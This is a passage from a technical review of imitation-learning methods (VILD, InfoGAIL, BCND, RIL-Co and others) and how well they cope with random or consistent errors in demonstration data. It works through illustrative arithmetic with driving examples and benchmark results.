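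In a bachelor's thesis, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) compared scattered and shared errors in a 5-by-5 grid. The learner used ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with no reliability variable. In one test, 80% of the trajectories had a 50% chance of a random wrong move at every step, yet the recovered rewards led to the goal in all 100 runs. In another, all demonstrators shared the same distortions in randomly chosen moves, and some runs failed even when each move had only a 5% chance of distortion. The grid is tiny, and the percentages aren't directly comparable because a shared distortion can affect every trajectory, but the pattern is what we would expect from the airport example.

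Another option is to treat the second group as a separate behaviour instead of as noise. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) sorts demonstrations into clusters and infers a reward function for each. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, used this kind of approach to find distinct driving styles in a large set of GPS records. They also showed that a good initial clustering helps expectation-maximisation avoid poor solutions. With Shenzhen's data, such a method might put the empty taxis in their own cluster, but someone would still have to decide which cluster to imitate. Most methods of this type also can't handle large continuous state spaces, according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026).

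More data can't settle which group is right, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. For example, a driver who wants short trips and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants long trips but always picks the worst route for that goal. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple. Zheng and colleagues rule out the second explanation by requiring α to be at least 0, and they favour the larger group by assuming that most α are close to 1. Both assumptions are sensible for a well-run taxi fleet, but the researchers chose them rather than inferring them from the GPS data.

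### Is 10% a limit?

Zheng and colleagues tested the method at only one rate of random noise, 10%, in both experiments. They reported no failure at a higher rate and proved no theorem with a threshold, so how the method would do at 20% or 30% is unknown. Hussein and colleagues therefore overstated the evidence when they wrote in their workshop paper that the method "can only handle until 10% of the data is random noise". In their later conference paper, they gave no percentage and wrote only of methods for "a limited amount of random noise".

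The prior has no cut-off at 10% either. It gives a 10% chance of an α below 0.1, which happens to match the noise rate in the tests, but the data can override this starting assumption. Zheng and colleagues also varied β² from 0.5 to 4 on the taxi data, which changes that chance from 47% to 0.2%. They found that detection was not very sensitive to the setting, although it could get worse at high values, where the prior makes a low α very unlikely.

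Hussein and colleagues also object that the prior depends mostly on the task. Zheng and colleagues tuned their settings carefully on the grid worlds and used them unchanged on the taxis, which suggests that the settings carry over to some extent. But these are only two tasks, and careful tuning is harder when nobody knows which demonstrations are bad.

A related method does come with a proven condition on the number of errors. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that learn a reward from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The method gives each judgement its own correction term and penalises the term's absolute size, which is equivalent to using a Laplace prior. If s of n judgements are wrong, the bound on the squared error in the reward contains a term proportional to s/n. This ratio is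 1% for 100 errors in 10,000 judgements and 0.1% for 1,000 errors in a million. If 10% of judgements are always wrong, the ratio stays at 10% however much data is collected, so the bound no longer guarantees that the error will vanish, although it doesn't prove that learning fails. The guarantee also covers intentional errors, as long as the corrections they require stay below a fixed size.

Hussein and colleagues' remaining objection was that the method of Zheng and colleagues "cannot handle structured adversarial behavior". The empty taxis are a partial counterexample, because their routes were structured and the method could still pick them out. But empty taxis made at most a tenth of the training trips. In Hussein and colleagues' simulated tests, the wrong demonstrations sometimes outnumbered the correct ones, and a method that assumes most drivers are reliable does not handle that case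 well.

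## Demonstrators of unequal skill: VILD and InfoGAIL

VILD (variational imitation learning with diverse-quality demonstrations) can work when most demonstrators are poor, provided that their errors average out, whereas the taxi method assumes that most drivers are reliable. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) designed VILD for crowdsourced datasets, which mix experts and amateurs whom nobody has rated.

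In 2021, Hussein and colleagues cited VILD as research on random noise, along with the taxi method and InfoGAIL, a 2017 method that separates styles of driving. The description fits VILD but not InfoGAIL, which has no way to detect noise.

### Good intentions and unsteady hands

In VILD's model, every demonstrator knows what to do. At each moment, demonstrator k chooses an action a from the optimal policy but executes a slightly different action,

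u = a + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σₖ.

An expert has a small σₖ and an amateur has a large one. These errors are executed, because the car responds to u, and the recordings don't contain the intended action a. Zheng and colleagues gave each action its own reliability. VILD instead uses one noise size per person for each control, such as the steering wheel, so all of a person's actions provide evidence about it.

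VILD requires labels showing which recordings come from the same person, but not how skilled that person is. Other methods of the time required experts to provide confidence scores or rankings. If the identity labels are missing, each recording can be treated as coming from a different person.

Suppose two drivers' steering angles both average to the correct angle, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first driver and 0.5 for the second. The standard way to combine readings of unequal precision is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. That gives weights of 1/0.01 = 100 for the first driver and 1/0.25 = 4 for the second, a ratio of 25 to 1. With these weights, the average of one reading from each driver has a typical error of 0.098. With equal weights, the typical error is 0.255, which is worse than using the first driver alone.

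The difficulty is that the weights depend on the noise sizes, and measuring the noise requires knowing the correct angle.

### Estimating the noise and the reward together

Supervised learning can fit a policy and the noise sizes directly to the recordings. Tangkaratt and colleagues built this version as a baseline called BC-D. Like all behaviour cloning, it is prone to the compounding errors described earlier, so VILD instead infers a reward r(s,a) and trains a policy to maximise it in a simulator.

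It builds on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. Each recorded action u contributes the factor

∫ exp(r(s,a)) · N(u; a, σₖ²) da

to the probability of the data, where N(u; a, σₖ²) is the Gaussian density of executing u when intending a. The integral covers every action the driver might have intended. For each one, it multiplies how good the action would have been by how easily this driver could have turned it into u.

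That calculation is too expensive when there are many states and controls. The "variational" part of the method replaces it with a neural network that estimates the intended action from the state, the executed action and the driver's identity. Training the network maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the integral. For a single control, this means making

r(s,a) − (u − a)²/(2σₖ²)

large on average, with a bonus for keeping the estimate spread out. The first term pulls the estimate towards actions with a high reward, and the second pulls it towards what the driver actually did.

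Suppose the current reward makes exp(r) a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and both drivers steer to 0.3. The estimated intended angle is 0.24 for the steadier driver and 0.04 for the other. The steadier driver's action therefore counts as evidence that the reward should favour angles near 0.3, while the other driver's action counts mostly as a slip.

Training repeats these steps:

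1. Run the current policy in the simulator.
2. Improve the estimates of what the demonstrators intended.
3. Move each σₖ² towards the average squared distance between that demonstrator's executed and intended actions.
4. Raise the reward for the intended actions and lower it for the actions of the current policy.
5. Train the policy on the new reward.

Step 3 includes a penalty on large variances. Without it, the method could explain every recorded action as noise.

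In step 4, VILD also samples the better demonstrators more often, choosing each with a probability proportional to 1/σₖ². The steadier of the two drivers supplies 96% of the samples. Fully correcting for this uneven sampling would multiply the weight of the other driver's samples by 13 and give both drivers equal influence. VILD caps the multiplier at 1, so the steadier driver keeps about 13 times as much influence on the reward. Tangkaratt and colleagues accepted this bias because bad demonstrations give little information about what to reward.

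### Ten demonstrators, mostly bad

The main benchmark used four simulated locomotion tasks. For each task, Tangkaratt and colleagues trained a good policy on the true reward, then created ten demonstrators by adding noise to its actions, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. On HalfCheetah, the original policy scored 4,624. The three least noisy demonstrators scored about 4,000 or more, but the fourth scored only 1,853 and the three noisiest had negative scores.

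The table shows the average scores of the learned policies over five runs. The other methods include generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

| Task | Original policy | VILD | VILD with even sampling | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,624 | 4,559 | 1,848 | 1,244 |
| Ant | 4,349 | 3,719 | 1,426 | 1,417 |
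| Walker2d | 4,963 | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,795 |
| Humanoid | 5,093 | 3,781 | 4,840 | 4,274 |

On HalfCheetah, VILD did better than every demonstrator, although seven of the ten were poor. Much of the gain on the first three tasks came from sampling the better demonstrators more often. Humanoid is the exception, probably because noise did little harm there: the demonstrator whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 scored 5,220, slightly more than the original policy.

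VILD also ranked the ten demonstrators accurately by noise size, although its estimates were less precise for the worst ones. BC-D and plain behaviour cloning did much worse than VILD overall. That comparison doesn't show how much inferring a reward helped, because of the three, only VILD could train in a simulator.

### Noise that breaks the assumption

A second set of tests used noise that grew during each run and with the size of the action, as it does in human movement. A fixed σₖ can't represent this. VILD's score fell by 4% on HalfCheetah, 9% on Ant and 10% on Walker2d, and it rose on Humanoid. With even sampling, the scores fell by 25% to 42%. The extra weight on good demonstrators apparently made up for some of the mismatch, since it only requires ranking the demonstrators by noise roughly correctly. But the noise at every step was still Gaussian with mean zero, so these tests didn't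 cover bias.

In *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, the conference version of the work, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020) also tested VILD on the spacecraft game LunarLander, adding half-Gaussian noise to the settings of a good policy instead of to its actions. Half-Gaussian noise falls on only one side of zero, so the resulting errors may well have leaned in one direction. VILD still learned a good policy and did better than GAIL and InfoGAIL, and its noise estimates were lower for the three best demonstrators than for the three worst. It did less well with uniform sampling.

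This is the closest of their tests to consistent error, but the demonstrators with the largest disturbances were also the most variable, so looking for variability would have identified the demonstrators to distrust.

The conference paper also includes demonstrations from people who controlled a simulated robot arm over the internet, moving it to an object. According to the project's code repository, *vild code*, there were 10 demonstrations of about 500 steps each. After 5 million simulated steps, VILD did better than all the other methods except InfoGAIL with its best setting, which reached a similar score but fluctuated between good and poor performance. Ten demonstrations of one simple movement are not much evidence about human error in general.

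### The steady driver who is always wrong

Suppose a third driver joins the two from the example. This driver is very steady, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but steers 0.3 too far to the right on average. Measured around each driver's own average, the inverse variances are 100, 4 and 400. A method that equates steadiness with skill would give the third driver 79% of the weight, and the combined angle would be off by 0.24. A plain average of the three drivers would be off by only 0.10.

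VILD avoids this exact mistake by measuring every driver against a shared estimate of the right action. If that estimate is correct, the third driver's average squared error is 0.05² + 0.3² = 0.0925, which gives a weight of about 11, compared with 100 for the first driver. But the shared estimate comes from the same three drivers. If it settles near the third driver's angle, that driver looks almost perfect and the first one looks noisy.

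None of the main experiments included a steady driver with a constant offset, so which of these happens is a matter of inference. Consider a simplified version of the model with one state, one best angle and equally many recordings from each driver. The solution that fits best is the one with the smallest product of the three estimated variances. There are two candidates:

- With the best angle at 0.04, the product is about 0.00020.
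- With the best angle at 0.29, the product is about 0.00008.

The second fits better, so joint estimation would probably not prevent VILD's error here. Sampling more often from the driver with the smallest estimated variance would then make the error worse.

Adding a second driver like the first reverses the result and brings the best angle back to about 0.02. VILD can therefore detect a steady bias when enough other steady drivers agree on the right action. But a saboteur could also make the false recordings steadier. If their standard deviation is 0.01, VILD selects the false angle even with two good drivers.

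Real driving might make the problem worse. A car that always steers too far right ends up in places where the other drivers seldom go, so their recordings contain few examples from those places that could reveal the error.

The Gaussian assumption is central to all this. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) calls it strict and proposes a mixture model instead. The later *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) lets a person's skill vary between states but still models low skill as extra randomness, as does *Good Better Best* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023).

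### InfoGAIL and styles of driving

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) addresses a different problem, in which demonstrators do the same task in different ways. Some drivers overtake on the left and others on the right, for example, and both can be fine. A learner that blends the two may do something no driver would. In the paper's tests, ordinary GAIL passed the other car on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, apparently to match the recordings of left-hand passes as well.

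InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, the latent code c. With two codes, the algorithm picks 0 or 1 at random before each run and keeps it fixed until the run ends. The policy becomes π(a|s,c), so it can drive differently under each code. It could also ignore the code, so another network, Q, tries to work out the code from the policy's behaviour. The policy earns a bonus of

E[log Q(c|s,a)] + H(c),

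where H(c) is the entropy of the code, or 0.69 for two equally likely codes. This is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the behaviour, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If the policy drives the same way under both codes, Q can do no better than 50% and the bonus is 0. If Q gives the right code a probability of 90%, the bonus is 0.59. As in GAIL, the policy also has to resemble the recordings, so inventing two arbitrary styles doesn't pay.

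Li and colleagues tested this in a racing simulator with 80 recorded drives, in which the car passed another on the left or the right. Without labels, InfoGAIL assigned 81.9% of the recorded state-action pairs to the correct side. K-means, a simple clustering method, got 55.4% right, and a neural network trained with the labels got 90.8%.

This objective doesn't measure quality. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 throughout would leave the score unchanged, so a code can't indicate which style is better. Li and colleagues assumed that the recordings came from distinct policies, all close to optimal. They warned that a flawed expert would produce a flawed policy, and suggested adding a separate reward for things like avoiding collisions. In one driving test, the policy trained with such a reward travelled slightly further on average than the human driver, but that test used no latent code.

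Li and colleagues listed skill among the things that might vary between demonstrators. InfoGAIL's codes could therefore happen to separate good drivers from bad ones, but someone would still have to pick the good code, as with the clustering methods for taxi routes. When Tangkaratt and colleagues ran InfoGAIL on Pendulum, a small control task, some codes gave good policies and others poor ones. On the larger benchmark tasks, all the codes performed about equally, so InfoGAIL had not separated the good demonstrators from the bad.

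The driving version's policy also has a fixed amount of random variation, so changing the code can change the average action but not the spread. Of the three drivers above, it might separate the one who always steers 0.3 too far right, but it could not represent the difference between the other two, who steer around the same angle with different amounts of noise. If InfoGAIL helps with bad demonstrations at all, it is more likely to help with consistent errors than with the random noise for which Hussein and colleagues cited it.

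## Learning when most of the data is correct: BCND and RIL-Co

VILD works without anyone judging the driving, but *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019), from the same year, proposed that people score a sample of the recorded state-action pairs. The scorers need not be able to perform the task, just as a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it. Each score r is the probability that a pair came from an optimal policy. If a share α of the dataset is optimal, weighting each pair by r/α makes the mixture resemble an optimal dataset. With α = 1/3, a pair with r = 0.9 counts 2.7 times and one with r = 0.05 counts 0.15 times. The method 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning) trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, then runs GAIL with these weights. In tests on simulated bodies, about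 a third of the data was optimal and an artificial labeller scored 20% of the pairs. The learned policies came close to the optimal one on most tasks.

Wu and colleagues tested random errors in the scores on only one task, where they did little harm. They didn't test a labeller with a consistent misconception, such as someone who thinks that stop signs on empty roads are optional. That labeller would presumably give high scores to a driver who rolls through them.

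Scoring thousands of pairs also takes a lot of work. Two methods from 2020 and 2021 avoid this scoring by assuming that most of the data is correct.

### BCND: trusting the most common action

*Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) introduces BCND, a method designed to work without scores or a simulator. BCND assumes that at each time step the expert follows the optimal policy with probability 1 − ε and, with a small probability ε, some other policy drawn from an unknown distribution. The errors are therefore actions the expert actually took rather than false labels.

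Sasaki and Yamashina assume that the probability ε is the same in every state, though they acknowledge that real errors more often depend on the state and leave that case to future work. They also assume that many episodes reach the same state, with the right action in some and a wrong one in others, because an action in a state that appears only once can't be compared with anything.

The algorithm is a loop around ordinary behaviour cloning:

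1. Give every recorded pair a weight of 1.
2. Split the dataset into five parts and train a separate policy network on each, multiplying each pair's penalty by its weight.
3. Average the probabilities from the five networks to get one policy, π_old.
4. Change the weight of each pair to π_old(a|s), the probability that this policy gives to the recorded action.
5. Return to step 2 with fresh networks, and stop after five rounds.

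From the second round on, the networks therefore maximise the average of

π_old(a|s) · log π(a|s)

over the recorded pairs. An action that the old policy considered unlikely has little influence on the new one. Training 25 networks instead of one makes the method about 25 times as expensive as behaviour cloning.

### The reweighting by hand

Suppose the recordings at the blind corner contain "brake" 60% of the time and "accelerate" 40% of the time. In the first round all weights are 1, so a flexible policy learns 0.6 and 0.4. In the second round, braking counts for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and accelerating for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Dividing by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31. The third round multiplies the original shares by these new probabilities, which gives 0.77 and 0.23.

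Each round multiplies the ratio between the two actions by 1.5, which is their ratio in the recordings. After five rounds the ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the policy brakes 88% of the time.

The same arithmetic lowers the probability of the correct action when it starts out less likely than the incorrect one. The table shows the probability of braking in four cases, ignoring any error in fitting the networks.

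| Recorded at the corner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% brake, 40% accelerate | 60% | 69% | 77% | 88% |
| 40% brake, 60% accelerate | 40% | 31% | 23% | 12% |
| 30% brake, 17.5% for each of four wrong actions | 30% | 42% | 56% | 79% |
| 30% brake, 70% accelerate | 30% | 16% | 7% | 1% |

In the second row, BCND does worse than the behaviour cloning it was meant to improve on. Plain cloning would brake on 40% of visits, and five rounds of reweighting reduce that to 12%. In the earlier example, the saboteur's 26 edits made "accelerate" 52% of the recordings, and the same reweighting would make the policy accelerate on 60% of visits.

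In the last two rows, 70% of the recorded actions are wrong. If the wrong actions differ from one another, the policy ends up braking on most visits, but if they are all the same, it almost never brakes. As in a simple vote count, the correct action only has to be more common than any single wrong one. Unlike a vote count, BCND increases the most common action's lead with every round, whether that action is correct or not.

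### Three kinds of error at the same rate

Sasaki and Yamashina tested BCND on four locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They first trained a good policy on the true reward, then let it record demonstrations while another policy took over at a fraction ε of the time steps. They varied ε from 0 to 0.5. The other policy was one of three kinds:

- *Uniform*: each control takes a random value between −1 and 1.
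- *Gaussian*: the correct action plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
- *Constant*: every control is set to zero.

BCND did worst with the constant errors. Sasaki and Yamashina suggest that the most common action in the data may have been close to zero with these errors. They had already conceded that the method will imitate the wrong policy if that policy produces the main peak in the recorded actions. This can happen when ε is large or when the wrong actions cluster more tightly than the right ones.

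The second cause can defeat BCND even when most of the data is correct. Take a single control and 30% errors, and suppose the expert's actions vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.3. Any narrow window of values, say 0.02 wide, then holds at most about 2% of the recordings from the expert. Uniform errors add 0.3% to each window. Constant errors put the full 30% into the window around zero, so the tallest peak is in the wrong place although 70% of the actions are right. (BCND's networks describe each control with a bell curve and start from a compromise between the two groups, so they need not jump to such a spike. The arithmetic shows why it attracts them.)

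This experiment is more direct evidence that concentration matters than the comparison by Yang and colleagues, whose aimed changes were probably larger than their random ones. Here the noise rate is the same, and the constant errors are the smallest. If the correct value of a control is 0.5, the squared error averages 1 for the Gaussian policy, 0.58 for the uniform one and 0.25 for the constant one. The uniform and constant policies' actions both average zero, so they would shift a simple mean of the recordings equally far. The main difference is that the constant policy's actions are all the same.

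Because the errors were executed, a body that goes limp for a moment will end up in different states from one that jerks at random, which could also explain part of the gap. Setting the action to zero is a consistent error, but nobody chose zero to be particularly harmful. A motor that sometimes fails to respond would produce the same recordings.

### How much the reweighting adds

BCND modifies behaviour cloning by averaging several networks and reweighting the data. Sasaki and Yamashina separated the effects of these changes in a test with 50,000 noisy pairs per task. The scores below are averages of three runs, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the original expert.

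| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloning network | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Five cloning networks, averaged | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| One network with reweighting | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Full BCND | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Averaging alone more than doubled the score, and reweighting raised it by a similar amount, but full BCND still got only about a third of the way to the expert's level on Walker2d. With uniform errors at a rate of 30%, more data hardly helped the plain average of five networks, while BCND kept improving until it reached the expert's level.

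BCND tolerated a high rate of scattered errors in a comparison with 2IWIL. Sasaki and Yamashina pooled equal amounts of demonstrations with noise rates from 5% to 100%, so about half the recorded actions were random. BCND still scored 1.06 on Ant, 1.09 on HalfCheetah and 1.00 on Hopper. 2IWIL, which had the added help of a simulator, scored 1.04, 1.02 and 1.22. Its confidence scores were crude, because the researchers gave full confidence only to recordings without any errors and none to the rest. GAIL without confidence scores stayed at about 0.1 or below. All the errors in this pool were uniformly random, though, so no single wrong action could be as common as the right one.

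Human errors follow a different pattern. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) uses BCND as one of the baselines for a newer method, Counter-BC, which assumes that the demonstrator may have intended any action within some distance of the recorded one. Counter-BC trains a policy to give consistent actions while staying within that distance of the recordings. The tests used artificial demonstrations and demonstrations from 20 volunteers, and the tasks included crossing an intersection, balancing a pole and driving a simulated racing car.

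BCND sometimes did better than Counter-BC, but only when the artificial demonstrator took exactly the right action most of the time and a random one otherwise. When every action was slightly off, or when the demonstrations came from people, Counter-BC did better. Sagheb and Losey were testing their own method, Counter-BC, but we would expect this pattern given BCND's assumption. A person using a joystick is slightly off nearly all the time, so there may be no cluster of exactly correct actions for BCND to weight more heavily.

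Counter-BC doesn't solve the problem of agreement either. It assumes that all the teachers are trying to show the same task and that their errors make the underlying policy look more complicated than it is. A driver who accelerates at every blind corner gives a simple demonstration, so nothing in the method calls for more than a small correction.

### RIL-Co: a mixture of drivers

BCND works on the actions within each state. RIL-Co (robust imitation learning with co-pseudo-labelling), the mixture-model method that Tangkaratt and colleagues proposed after VILD, considers whole state-action pairs. It describes the dataset by the density

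ρ′ = α ρ_E + (1 − α) ρ_N, with α > 0.5,

where ρ_E is how often each pair occurs when an expert drives and ρ_N is how often it occurs when non-experts drive. The non-experts don't have to err in any particular way. They could be unsteady, or steady and always 0.3 too far to the right, which the Gaussian model in VILD doesn't allow for. But they must contribute less than half of the data.

GAIL trains a learner to match the density of the demonstrations. If 70% of the dataset is expert driving and 30% isn't, a learner that matches it perfectly will drive like the non-experts 30% of the time. More data or a better optimiser would only bring the learner closer to this mixture.

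GAIL's classifier compares the demonstrations with the learner's own driving, and RIL-Co mixes non-expert pairs into the learner's side of this comparison. They make up a share λ of that side, which Tangkaratt and colleagues set to 0.5. (IC-GAIL, a second method from Wu and colleagues, also adds non-expert data to the learner's side, but uses confidence scores to do it.)

Suppose 70% of the demonstrations are expert, and the learner so far drives like an expert 20% of the time and like the non-experts otherwise. The learner's side is half its own driving and half added non-expert data. For every 100 pairs on each side, the classifier receives the following.

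| | Demonstrations | Learner's side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert pairs | 70 | 10 | 60 more in the demonstrations |
| Non-expert pairs | 30 | 90 | 60 more on the learner's side |

If pairs that appear under both labels cancelled out, the classifier would in effect train on 60 expert pairs marked "demonstration" and 60 non-expert pairs marked "learner", a clean dataset for telling good driving from bad.

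### How a symmetric loss cancels the noise

The cancellation depends on the loss, the penalty that the classifier tries to minimise. Let z be the classifier's score for a pair, positive if it thinks the pair is a demonstration. The penalty is ℓ(z) if the pair really is a demonstration and ℓ(−z) if it comes from the learner's side. A loss is symmetric if

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = c

for some constant c, whatever the score. When the same kind of pair appears once on each side, the two penalties then add up to c regardless of z, so these pairs give the classifier no reason to change its score.

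The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ), has this property. At a score of 2, the penalties are 0.12 and 0.88, which add up to 1, as they do at every score. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), corresponds to the usual GAIL objective and isn't symmetric. Its two penalties add up to 2.25 at a score of 2 but 1.39 at a score of 0. The logistic loss therefore pushes the scores of pairs that appear on both sides towards zero, even when they are on one side by mistake.

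In general, let κ be the share of the learner's driving that is expert-like. Expert pairs make up α of the demonstrations and κ(1 − λ) of the learner's side. With a symmetric loss, the total penalty on the noisy data equals

[α − κ(1 − λ)] × (penalty on perfectly labelled data) + a term that doesn't depend on the classifier.

As long as the bracket is positive, the classifier that does best on the noisy data also best separates experts from non-experts. The learner is trained to make the two sides hard to distinguish. It does so by raising κ, which shrinks the bracket.

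With λ = 0.5, the bracket is α − κ/2. For α = 0.7, it is still 0.2 when κ reaches 1, so the learner can reach fully expert driving. For α = 0.4, it reaches zero at κ = 0.8. Beyond that point, expert driving would be more common on the learner's side than in the demonstrations, and the classifier would start to penalise it, so an ideal learner would stop at 80%. Setting λ to 0 removes the added data, and the bracket then reaches zero at κ = α, so the learner stops once it has reproduced the mixture, as in GAIL.

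The proof assumes that everything the learner does is a mix of expert and non-expert driving. This is implausible early in training, when the car may drive in circles, which no demonstrator did.

A higher λ could also remove the need for a majority, but only if the data added to the learner's side is non-expert, and that data is unlabelled. With λ = 0.8, the bracket in the formula stays positive for any α above 0.2.

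### Finding the non-experts without labels

RIL-Co has to identify the non-expert pairs itself. The simplest approach is pseudo-labelling, which uses the classifier's own predictions as labels. Pairs that it rates as unlike expert driving go into the non-expert pool, and training continues. A classifier trained on its own predictions can become increasingly confident in them, including the wrong ones.

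Tangkaratt and colleagues therefore combined pseudo-labelling with co-training, which uses two classifiers. They divide the demonstrations into two parts and train one classifier on each, using the pairs that the other classifier labels as non-expert. If one classifier mislabels a few pairs by chance, the other may not repeat the mistake, because it was trained on different data.

Co-training helps less when the same mistake appears throughout the dataset. If the demonstrators habitually roll through stop signs, for example, a random split puts that behavior into both parts, and both classifiers will learn to treat it as normal.

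The saboteur's corner shows how much depends on this step. Suppose the dataset is perfect apart from the 26 edited pairs, so α is above 99%. If RIL-Co were given those 26 pairs as its non-expert sample, they would fill half of the learner's side, and the classifier would easily learn to reject them, even though they outnumber the correct pairs at the corner. Without labels, one of the classifiers first has to identify them as likely non-expert. But each edited pair combines an ordinary situation with an ordinary action, and the correct pairs are in the minority at the corner, so RIL-Co would probably miss the edits even though the dataset as a whole easily satisfies its majority assumption.

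### RIL-Co in the original tests and on Atari

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on continuous-control tasks with noise rates from 0 to 0.4, so expert demonstrations were always in the majority, and found it more robust than the leading methods of the time. They also compared it with VILD on data with Gaussian noise, the kind of error VILD was designed for.

RIL-Co did less well in an independent test by Yu and colleagues, who included it in their Atari experiments. The states came from a good player, and only the action labels were wrong. The table gives average scores over five runs with 30% of the labels wrong, which is within RIL-Co's assumption.

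| Game and method | Errors spread evenly | Errors agree on one substitute | Errors depend on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| KungFuMaster, GAIL | 3,873 | 15,915 | 1,370 |
| KungFuMaster, RIL-Co | 10,529 | 8,572 | 7,673 |
| Q*bert, GAIL | 7,776 | 11,534 | 9,923 |
| Q*bert, RIL-Co | 3,583 | 2,751 | 1,839 |
| Hero, GAIL | 12,963 | 14,034 | 13,796 |
| Hero, RIL-Co | 428 | 502 | 711 |

RIL-Co did better than GAIL in two of the three comparisons on KungFuMaster, and much worse in all three on the other two games. The results were similar at a noise rate of 50%, which RIL-Co's assumption excludes, except that RIL-Co did better in all three KungFuMaster comparisons.

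A majority of correct labels was not enough for good performance in these experiments, but that doesn't show that the theory is wrong. Yu and colleagues used a single recorded game as the demonstration, which left little data for training two classifiers. The observations were also screen images, and a false label changed only the action paired with an image, so the wrong pairs may have been hard for a classifier to detect.

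The type of noise affected RIL-Co's scores less than the choice of game did. In four of six comparisons across both noise rates, RIL-Co scored lower when the errors agreed with each other than when they were evenly spread, but most of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Datasets without a good majority

Yu and colleagues criticise a group of earlier methods, including RIL-Co and 2IWIL, for needing more optimal demonstrations than non-optimal ones. This is true of RIL-Co, but 2IWIL did well when only a third of the demonstrations were optimal. RIL-Co's assumption excludes the data in that test and many plausible crowdsourced datasets, in which a few experts work alongside many beginners. BCND could cope with some of these datasets if the beginners all make different mistakes, but if they share a bad habit, BCND will strengthen it.

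Small datasets are also a problem. A household robot might learn a task from five demonstrations, and if one person who misunderstood the task recorded three of them, the correct demonstrations are in the minority. Neither algorithm can detect this. Both would run normally and return a policy that fits the data well.

The assumption remains common in newer work. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, repair suspicious recordings instead of giving them less weight. Their filter measures how isolated each recorded value is from its neighbours and treats the least isolated half as clean, assuming that at least half of the data should be normal. A generative model trained on the clean half then estimates what the rest should have been. In their tests, the method did better than BCND, and it still did considerably better than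 other methods when the noise was biased in one direction.

Errors that agree with each other are less isolated, however, so a filter of this kind is less likely to flag them. Chen and colleagues also check states and actions separately, because different sensors often record them. Separate checks suit a sensor glitch, which produces a strange value on its own. But at the blind corner, "accelerate" is an ordinary action and the corner is a place the car visited, so each could pass its own check even though the combination is wrong.

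## What random errors cost over a long task

The methods described so far mostly measure noise one action at a time. A driver who slips at 5% of steps is fairly reliable by that measure, but has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a slip. The table gives the share of error-free recordings for other cases, including the 600-step, one-minute drive from earlier.

| Chance of an error at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 600 steps |
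|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | less than one in a trillion |

Sriraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data a learner needs grows as fast as these shares shrink. This result is the strongest reason to doubt that random noise is mild, because it holds even if the learner knows the noise rate and how the noisy actions are chosen.

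### Learning from a driver who slips

They use the noisy expert described earlier, who follows the good policy π* except on a share η of steps, when a noise policy ν picks the action. The learner has to match π* using only recordings of the noisy expert.

Plain behaviour cloning learns to match whoever made the recordings, which is the wrong goal when that person makes random errors. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues covers only this match. If a driver slips at 5% of steps, a learner that matches the driver perfectly will, like the driver, complete only 0.6% of 100-step drives without an error. Accumulated mistakes probably also contributed to the poor landings in Yu and colleagues' LunarLander tests, since a network that has learned even a few wrong actions can make many errors in one flight.

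A learner that knows η and ν can correct for them. It adds the known noise to each candidate policy, then picks the candidate whose noisy version fits the recordings best. Sriraman and colleagues measured the result by D, the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of two policies. D is 0 if the policies produce the same trajectories equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, they proved that, up to a constant factor,

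D(π*, π̂) ≤ (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recordings, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the allowed probability of failure.

Without noise, the first factor is 1 and the length of the task drops out, as in the result from Foster and colleagues. At η = 0.05, the factor is 187 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps, and it doubles roughly every 14 steps. The factor stays small if errors are rare enough that most recordings contain none. For example, it is 1.1 at η = 0.001 and 100 steps.

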